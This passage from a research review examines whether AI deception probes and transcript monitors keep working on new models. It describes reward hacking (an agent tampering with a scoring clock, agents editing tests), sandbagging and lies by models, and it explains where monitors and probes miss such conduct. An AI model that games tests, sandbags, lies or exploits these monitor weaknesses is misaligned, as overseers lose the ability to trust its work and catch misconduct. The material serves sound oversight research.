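This guarantees that the false alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most 5%. One particular set could still give a threshold with a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter method that keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Both methods met their guarantees in tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations.

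A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee good recall. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work, the monitor with a 20% false alarm limit caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset and 32% in another. A method that has labelled unsafe examples can guarantee detection instead. *Conf-Guard* (2026) limits how often a jailbreak conversation shows the user unsafe content before the monitor ends it. But a monitor could meet that guarantee by blocking every conversation, so the false alarm rate still matters.

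All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. The next safe answer is then no more likely to have the lowest score than any one of the calibration answers. When the next answer comes from a new model, a different process produces its score, so this reasoning no longer holds.

Much smaller changes can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a method that returns a set of possible answers, which should include the right one 90% of the time. They kept the trained models and questions the same but changed the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On one benchmark, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use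 had the same settings. When the settings differed, the sets included it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

The false-alarm rate can stay low even without the guarantee. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a spam filter was calibrated on harmless emails from one collection to give at most 1% false alarms. It flagged 2.1% of the harmless emails from another collection. The same method with GPT-4o's scores flagged none.

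Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured the effect of holding out whole groups. Their methods limit the share of errors among the cases that a detector accepts. In simulated data with six groups, they tested a method that was allowed to exceed its 10% error limit in at most one trial in ten. It never exceeded the limit when every group appeared in both calibration and test data, but it did so in 27 of 100 trials when they calibrated it on three groups and tested it on the other three.

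They also calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on some image generators and tested it on others. The detector never exceeded the 20% error limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always did when it included all three. One remedy is to calculate a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulated data, this reduced the failures from 27 in 100 to one in 100, but it also reduced the share of cases the detector accepted from 62% to 2%.

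Another approach is to treat each model as one calibration case, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does when estimating how models rank. With *K* exchangeable models, the chance that the next one has the lowest recall yet is at most 1/(*K* + 1). For the 20 releases in the text detector test, this would give about 95% confidence that recall on the next release is at least 3.8%, a bound too low to be useful. The bound also assumes that the next release is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and the paper warns that new families and changes over time can break this assumption.

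### What to report

A report of a test on later or unfamiliar models should include at least the six items below. The last column gives them for Nakajima and Mizuno's time split.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | The latest date of any material used to train, calibrate or choose the monitor | The release date of each tested version |
| Grouping rule | Which versions count as related, and which examples must stay on the same side of the split | Versions grouped by vendor; each abstract kept with all its rewrites |
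| Threshold source | The cases that set the threshold, the intended false positive rate and the rate on the held-out models | Set to flag 1% of human abstracts from papers that no detector trained on |
| Per-model results | Recall and false positive rate for each model, with the number of cases | A separate recall for each version, from 791 test papers per split |
| Worst case | The lowest recall and the highest false positive rate, with the models' names | 3.8% recall on Muse-Glimmer |
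| Number of held-out models | The number of models and of independent families, with an interval based on them | 20 versions from three vendors; two collapses, or 1% to 32% if the versions were independent |

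## Probes for lying under stricter splits

A false statement can read just like a true one, so a monitor that sees only a transcript may be unable to tell that a model is lying. An activation probe might detect the lie if the model's internal activity differs when it says something it believes to be false. Published scores for such probes range from perfect to far worse than chance, and much of the difference comes from what the testers held out.

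### A strong early result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B from a list of simple facts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Each fact appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear classifier learns to predict which instruction the model received, using activations from the start of the reply, such as "The blue whale is the...", before the statement becomes true or false. The reply is the same in both cases, so the classifier has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

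Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on very different situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was above 0.96. *Did you lie?*, an AISI study by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), gives the probe's recall as at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

This test held out the situations, the subject matter and the wording of the prompts, which is much stricter than a random split. But the probe was fitted and tested on the same model version, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would work on a later version or another model family.

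The recall figure also seems to depend on a mistake in the threshold. The method scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled tokens from all harmless replies and took the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting this lowered recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, so the old one flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. The error does not affect the AUROC.

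### Holding out the subject but not the template

Probes can score perfectly on a weaker test. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using true and false answers from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on each of the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations, with 12 facts per subject.

Every lie in this experiment followed the same role-play instruction, which began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompt for the word "fiction" would also have scored 1.000. The prompt template predicted the label and appeared in both the training and test data. Holding out the subject made the test no harder, because each subject had both honest and false answers. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

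In another, more informative experiment, Nyoma moved a probe to other model families with a method similar to Bakker and Louizos's. The mean AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed and 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies changed too.

### Different kinds of lie

To find which part of the 2025 recipe matters most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of short instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

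They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes for Gemma on ten datasets.

| Probe | How it was chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Original instruction pair | Copied from the 2025 study | Mean of 0.689 |
| Best general probe | Best on small samples from three of the ten datasets | Mean of 0.721 |
| Best matched probe | Best on each dataset's own test results | Mean of 0.797 |
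| Probe trained on the dataset itself | Random 80:20 split | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The best general probe gained only 0.032 over the original, while picking the best of 16 probes for each dataset gained 0.108. The second gain is an upper limit, because picking after seeing the results favours probes that scored well by chance. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would appear about 0.035 better than it was.

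But luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a separate dataset for each kind of deception, and the probe written for that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases. A team that knows which kind of deception it is looking for may therefore do better with a matched probe, but this doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

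On one dataset, where models lie under pressure about known facts, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe may have been reacting to the role, which called for lying.

The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers a wider range of lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of the benchmark's datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe trained on other data, at two depths in the network, and of a probe fitted to half of the dataset and tested on the other half.

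| What the model lies about | Probe from other data, early layer | Probe from other data, later layer | Probe fitted to the same dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

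On the third dataset, the probe trained on other data rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 87% of pairs. Using a later layer improved results on the first two datasets but made them much worse on the third, so a layer chosen using one kind of lie can work poorly on another.

Every lie in the second and fourth datasets is a denial of knowledge, so a probe fitted to one of them may have learned to recognise denials. Unlike the others, these probes also read the model's activations after a follow-up question asking the model whether it had been deceptive. The high scores in the last column therefore don't prove that lies are easy to detect with the right training data.

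Fine-tuning a whole language model to detect lies had the same problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies from 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. As with guard models tested on withheld failures, transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity between the training and test examples. A detector trained on models falsely denying one ability worked well on models pretending to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

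### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie, but a deployed model that deceives its users would do so without being told. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) measured how much this difference matters. In its scenarios, an AI assistant has damaging information, such as a report of a data leak, and a user asks about a related subject. Only some of the deceptive replies followed an added instruction to deceive.

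Paired AUROC measures how often the probe scored a deceptive reply higher than a truthful reply to the same question. It was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. At the study's threshold, the probe flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter one.

The larger model's overall AUROC of 0.98 hid this weakness because only 122 of the 2,928 lies (4%) were spontaneous. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly but guessed on the spontaneous ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.979 (0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5).

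Many of the missed lies were subtle. In one scenario, shipments containing hidden explosives had passed a checkpoint, and both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" reply disclosed this in such similar words that a careful reader would struggle to tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better results with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous lies in this study came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive.

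| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better to instructed lies than the reverse. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect more obvious ones. If this holds for other models, a small set of spontaneous lies could be more useful for training than a large set of instructed ones.

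The figure of 0.918 probably overestimates how well a new monitor would do, because it is the best result from several choices of which tokens to use in training and testing. The comparison was also easier than the one by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who matched each lie with a truthful reply to the same question. Luikham sorted the model's replies into honest and deceptive groups whose scenarios may differ, so the probe could have raised its score by recognising situations in which the model tends to lie.

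A finer classification failed to transfer from instructed to spontaneous replies. Luikham trained a classifier on instructed replies to separate fabrication, omission and honesty, but it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

Labelling a reply as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

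A model's deceptive act may be a reflex rather than a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. A model told to role-play a liar may just be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may still be sincere. A probe that works on reflexes or role-play might miss strategic deception, and researchers need good examples of strategic deception to check whether it does.

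Even simpler labels can be unreliable. One Liars' Bench dataset labels a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies, it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all the disputed lies were honest answers and the other labels were right, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 66% and an AUROC of about 0.83. Low scores on this dataset are therefore partly due to the labels. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information.

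To get firmer labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and to mention it in their reasoning. One model treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates her words into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The researchers fitted a new probe to each model with the 2025 recipe. The probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 for instructed lies on the original models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

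Cooney and colleagues also developed a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?". Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why both probes had failed, they ran the gender test on an ordinary model that got the hidden behaviour from its instructions instead of from training. The 2025 recipe still scored about 0.50, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie in either case. The new probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused the new probe's earlier failure.

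This way of labelling has its own bias. To show that a model is lying, researchers need some other way to find out what it believes, such as reading its written reasoning. The test therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can expose, and those may be the lies that probes are most needed to catch. A different split can't fix this, because those lies never enter the data.

### Refitting the probe for each new model

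Defenders of probes can reply that a team can refit the probe for each new model using the same list of facts and instructions, so only the fitting procedure has to generalise.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Cooney and colleagues, who repeated the 2025 recipe on 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested each probe on trivia questions that the model could answer correctly, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with a median of 0.84, and tended to be higher for more capable models. The recipe works on many models when a prompt induces the lie.

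Success on one version still doesn't guarantee success on the next. The table compares some of the successive versions in the study.

| Earlier version | Balanced accuracy | Later version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.72 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.83 |
| GLM-5 | 0.94 | GLM-5.1 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.89 | Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 |
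| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.84 |

Changes that improve a probe on one model may not help on another either. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training data of Natarajan and colleagues. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B, and the median across all the models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

Cooney and colleagues also used labelled lies to choose the layer and classifier type for each model. These lies came from the same kind of trivia test, though with different prompts and questions. To apply the recipe to a new model, a team would have to collect such lies first. A prospective test of the recipe would fix the instructions, the facts, the rule for choosing a layer and the source of the threshold before a model's release.

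Refitting a probe corrects for a new model but not for a new kind of lie. The probes for the 13 models with hidden behaviours were all newly fitted and still did little better than chance. A refitted probe may also need to be trained on more varied lies than the original. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on other models' replies and applied them to an 8-billion-parameter model's own replies, the probes flagged more than half of the truthful ones when set for high recall.

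Training a model against one monitor can also degrade another monitor that developers held out of the training, and no split of past data reproduces this effect.

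## Language models that read transcripts for misconduct

A prompted language model needs a split even though it has no training set, because the known cases that its builder used to revise the instructions and set the threshold serve as training data. Suppose a monitor catches 70 of 100 known cases of cheating, and its builder adds a line to the instructions for each kind of miss until it catches 95. The monitor may still miss 30% or more of new cases. AISI treats the counts from its cheating monitor as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

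The benchmark may also have been in the pretraining data of the monitor's underlying model, which makes a high score hard to interpret, as it did with the well-known web attacks. Most published tests use a strong, recent monitor to read transcripts from an older or smaller model, but a monitor in use may be older or weaker than the model it reads.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses prompted monitors to look for misconduct in its own evaluations. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset for checking whether such monitors work. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of agents, built on 21 models, working on 403 software and research tasks. It mainly covers reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

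| Kind of transcript | Number | Origin |
|---|---:|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Arose without any instruction to cheat |
| Behaviour related to sandbagging | 1,505 | Instructed |
| Harmless | 1,014 | Checked by a person |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Not checked; METR expects about 6% to be mislabelled |

The remaining transcripts show other unprompted behaviour, such as giving up early. A 6% error rate in the unchecked group would mean about 490 mislabelled transcripts, nearly five times the number of reward hacks. METR therefore tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

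The monitors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as a reminder of the task. They gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, the best recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. METR could review the false alarms this rate would produce in its own evaluations, but a company with a million harmless transcripts would have 50,000 false alarms.

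The sandbagging figure is weak evidence about other models, because all 1,505 instructed runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose it because its raw reasoning was available and it followed the instructions to sandbag far more often than DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen models did. The monitor, GPT-5, was also about six months newer than the model it monitored.

In the instructed runs, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, which would have given the answer away. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit out these mentions and found no wrong edits in the hundred runs it checked. The sabotage in the edited runs was still instructed, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

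The reward hacks are more realistic, but the 103 cases come from 21 models, an average of about five each, which is too few to measure recall for each model. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then checked each one by hand. The test leaves out any hacks these methods missed, so recall on all reward hacks may be below 87%.

Even so, some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the clock that the scoring script used. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its monitors also missed a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other means.

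The monitors almost always gave a score of either 0 or 10, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold. If a monitor gives 4% of harmless transcripts a 10 and the rest a 0, no threshold gives a 1% false positive rate, because the strictest threshold that flags anything still flags 4% of the harmless transcripts.

METR used one set of instructions for every monitor and didn't try to improve it, so better instructions might raise the scores. But METR doesn't consider a good result on MALT enough evidence that a monitor will catch real misconduct, and it advises against relying on transcripts alone to catch sandbagging. MALT contains no severe sandbagging by models that weren't told to sandbag.

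### One benchmark from eleven datasets

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) put reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets, including MALT, into a common format. Its main test used 5,021 examples from six of these datasets. Each monitor received the same instructions and gave each example a probability of being a reward hack.

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, across all the examples pooled together. But the monitors did worse on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns. The table shows the accuracy of the five monitors that read all six datasets, with any probability above 50% counted as an alarm.

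| Monitor | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four strongest monitors lost 10.7 to 15.9 points of accuracy and about 25 to 28 points of recall. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest monitor overall, was the most accurate on the agent transcripts, probably more because of the threshold than because it separates harmful from harmless transcripts better. It tends to give high scores, even to 35% of all harmless examples, so it misses fewer cases when the other monitors flag too few. Gemini and Qwen still had slightly higher AUROC than GPT-5 Nano on the agent transcripts.

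MALT and TRACE differ from the other datasets in tool use, length, kinds of misconduct and labelling, so the test can't show which of these differences made them harder. The drop might also have been larger if the test had included longer transcripts. Quan and colleagues left out everything above 32,000 tokens, which by their counts removed 153 examples, all from MALT and more than a quarter of its selection. Later agents are likely to produce more transcripts of that length.

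A sixth monitor, Grok 4.1 Fast, matched Gemini's pooled AUROC of 0.960, but only because Grok's figure excludes MALT. The vendor withdrew the model before Quan and colleagues had finished the test. This could happen to any monitor built on a commercial model, and a replacement model needs a new test even if the instructions stay the same.

Quan and colleagues also trained a monitor by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an example was a reward hack. They left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, with three training runs for each.

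| Dataset left out | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |

Fine-tuning helped on five of the six datasets, with a mean gain of 0.036, but that gain depends on one dataset, Jozdien. The other five had a mean loss of about 0.005. A team that fine-tuned this monitor for an unfamiliar source could see anything from a large gain to a substantial loss.

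Some of the fine-tuned monitor's mistakes also became much more confident. Its average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes assigning a low probability to the right answer, rose from 0.550 to 1.373 even though the mean AUROC improved. A system that sends only uncertain cases for further review would miss these mistakes.

The fine-tuned monitor had an AUROC of 0.997 when all six datasets appeared in both the training and test data, with identical prompts kept on the same side of the split. Its mean AUROC was 0.895 when a whole dataset was held out. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, but the gap resembles the one Fomin found for prompt-attack probes.

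Changing the task format reduced performance more. RH-Detect also has multiple-choice questions, which test for behaviour such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. The table shows the same small model's AUROC on both formats.

| Fine-tuning data | AUROC on free-form answers and transcripts | AUROC on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form answers and transcripts | 0.997 | 0.445 |
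| Multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

In each case, fine-tuning on one format produced a nearly perfect score on that format and a score at chance or below on the other, where the model had done better before fine-tuning. A score of 0.999 on the training format did not indicate this failure. The difference in format may not fully explain it, because the two formats also contain different kinds of misconduct.

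### Keeping whole problems out of training

Agents cheat much more on some tasks than on others, so a monitor can score well by recognising the task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in two ways. It splits 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems so that 375 problems are used for training and 315 others for testing. Its main score is also how often the monitor ranks a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, averaged over the problems that have both.

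A prompted monitor, also based on Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.922 when attempts were pooled and 0.785 within problems. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.995 when the agent could edit only its solution, but 0.672 when the agent could also edit the tests.

Recognising problems probably explains only part of the difference between 0.922 and 0.785. The easier setting also counts for more in the pooled score, because it supplies 69% of the shortcuts in the test set but only 35% of the problems in the average. Reporting only the pooled score would have hidden the poor result on test editing, the more alarming kind of cheating.

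Trained detectors did much better than the prompted monitor on the new problems. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.953 within problems, and a combination of activation probes and simple code features reached 0.997. However, all the detectors were trained on attempts by Qwen3-8B in the same two settings, so these scores are evidence about new problems but not about new models.

The probes transferred unevenly to a different coding environment. A probe that Jiang and colleagues had selected by cross-validation on their training problems had an AUROC of 0.634 there, while another type of probe reached 0.917. The cross-validation kept each problem within a single fold, but it could not show which probe would work in a new environment. Probes not trained on test tampering detected it less well (0.76 to 0.82) than they detected other shortcuts withheld from training (0.99).

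Most of the shortcuts came from prompts that permitted them, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the probes on attempts where the prompt did not permit shortcuts. In the setting where the agent could not edit the tests, 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%) were shortcuts. The probes caught 70% to 87% of these at thresholds set on the earlier data, and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts. This is encouraging for anyone who has to prompt models to misbehave to get examples of misconduct, although 37 cases on ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

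The choice of label also affects transfer. Jiang and colleagues counted an attempted shortcut as misconduct whether or not it worked. In the setting with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts ranked attempted ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained on all attempts. A later, more capable model may succeed more often at the same shortcut, and if only successes count as misconduct, the same behaviour will then be labelled differently between versions.

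### When models cheat on different tasks

A monitor can catch a smaller share of one model's cheating than another's, even if it reads both models' transcripts equally well, because the models may cheat on different tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cheating on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, whichever model it reads. If model A does 80% of its cheating on easy tasks, the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it catches) is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. If model B does only 40% of its cheating on easy tasks, recall is 68%.

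In general, let *w*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) be the share of model A's cheating that happens on task *t*, and *r*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) the monitor's recall on that cheating. The difference in overall recall is

*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [ *w*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) − *w*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) ] *r*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) [ *r*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) − *r*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) ].

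The first sum measures the change in tasks, and the second measures the change in recall on the same tasks. In the example, the first sum is −18 points and the second is zero. The calculation needs a value of *r*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) for every task on which B cheats, so it works only for tasks on which both models cheat.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a gap of this kind. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of principles, one of which forbids gaming evaluations. They then trained these copies and the original model in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and all the models learned to cheat.

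To measure this, they used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. Three Claude models served as monitors, with thresholds set to flag 2% of the honest solutions that the monitored models had written before learning to cheat. On Impossible-SWEbench, one of the two benchmarks, all three monitors caught fewer of the principled copies' hacks than of the original model's.

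When Khursheed and colleagues looked only at the 70 tasks on which every model had cheated, each monitor caught about the same share of hacks from models trained on principles as from the others. The overall gap in detection therefore came mostly from differences in the tasks, rather than from training on principles making cheating harder to recognise. With so few tasks, the comparison could have missed a small difference in the transcripts themselves, and the study covers only one model family at one size.

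The matched comparison tests whether the monitor detects hacks as well in the new model's transcripts as in the old model's. The unmatched comparison is closer to what a company would experience, since its monitor would miss more of the principled copies' hacks. The remedy depends on the cause, because a monitor that is weak on certain tasks needs better coverage of those tasks, whichever model it reads.

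### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Many transcripts include the model's reasoning, and a monitor may depend on it. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging but detected reward hacking about as well as before. METR suspects that reward hacking leaves evidence in the code, while sandbagging may appear only in the reasoning. However, few of the reward hacks had visible reasoning to hide, so the reward hacking result is weak evidence.

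METR also rewrote the reasoning to resemble text that models sometimes produce naturally, such as vague notes or a mixture of languages. The monitors did about as well as before. But the rewritten reasoning keeps most of the original content, which a later model may leave out. Hiding the reasoning from the monitors is therefore the harsher test, and any team with old transcripts can run it.

Whether seeing the reasoning helps depends on the monitor. In tests by Quan and colleagues, removing it lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. A team that replaces a monitor's underlying model therefore has to test again which parts of the transcript to show it.

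Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in their pre-release tests, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI concluded in November 2026, from what it calls imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Both findings are reasons not to assume that a monitor's old score still applies to a new model, though neither measures a particular monitor's recall on a particular new model.

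### The missing test

None of these experiments shows how well a fixed monitor keeps working as new models come out. Khursheed and colleagues came closest, because they kept the monitors and thresholds fixed and gave every model the same tasks. But their "later" models were retrained copies of one small model, and the monitors were much more capable than the models whose transcripts they read.

A prospective test with a frozen monitor is still missing. The team would have to fix the monitor's threshold, underlying model version, instructions, method of splitting long transcripts and treatment of reasoning. Each later model would then attempt the same tasks as earlier models, and reviewers would label which of its transcripts showed misconduct and which were honest.

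Collecting enough misconduct would be the hardest part. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a fall in recall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent cases needed from each model is about

*n* = 7.84 × [ *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

Detecting a fall from 87% to 77% would take about 230 cases from each model, more than twice as many reward hacks as MALT has from all 21 models combined. If a model cheated in 0.9% of its attempts, as Qwen3-8B did when it had no permission to cheat, the team would need more than 25,000 attempts to find 230 cases.

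Tasks with contradictory tests would reduce the work of finding cases by hand, because passing them is itself evidence of cheating. The tasks still need checking, though, and Khursheed and colleagues had to discard 120 of the 696 altered tasks in Impossible-SWEbench because the altered test files were broken. The tasks are also public, so a later model may have seen them in training. They cover only one kind of misconduct, and no comparable tasks automatically label transcripts for sandbagging or sabotage.

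The team would report each later model's recall on all its misconduct and on the tasks where the earlier models also misbehaved. If recall fell on those shared tasks, the monitor would be worse at reading the new model's transcripts than the earlier models'. If recall fell overall but not on the shared tasks, the new model would be misbehaving more often on tasks where the monitor was already weak.
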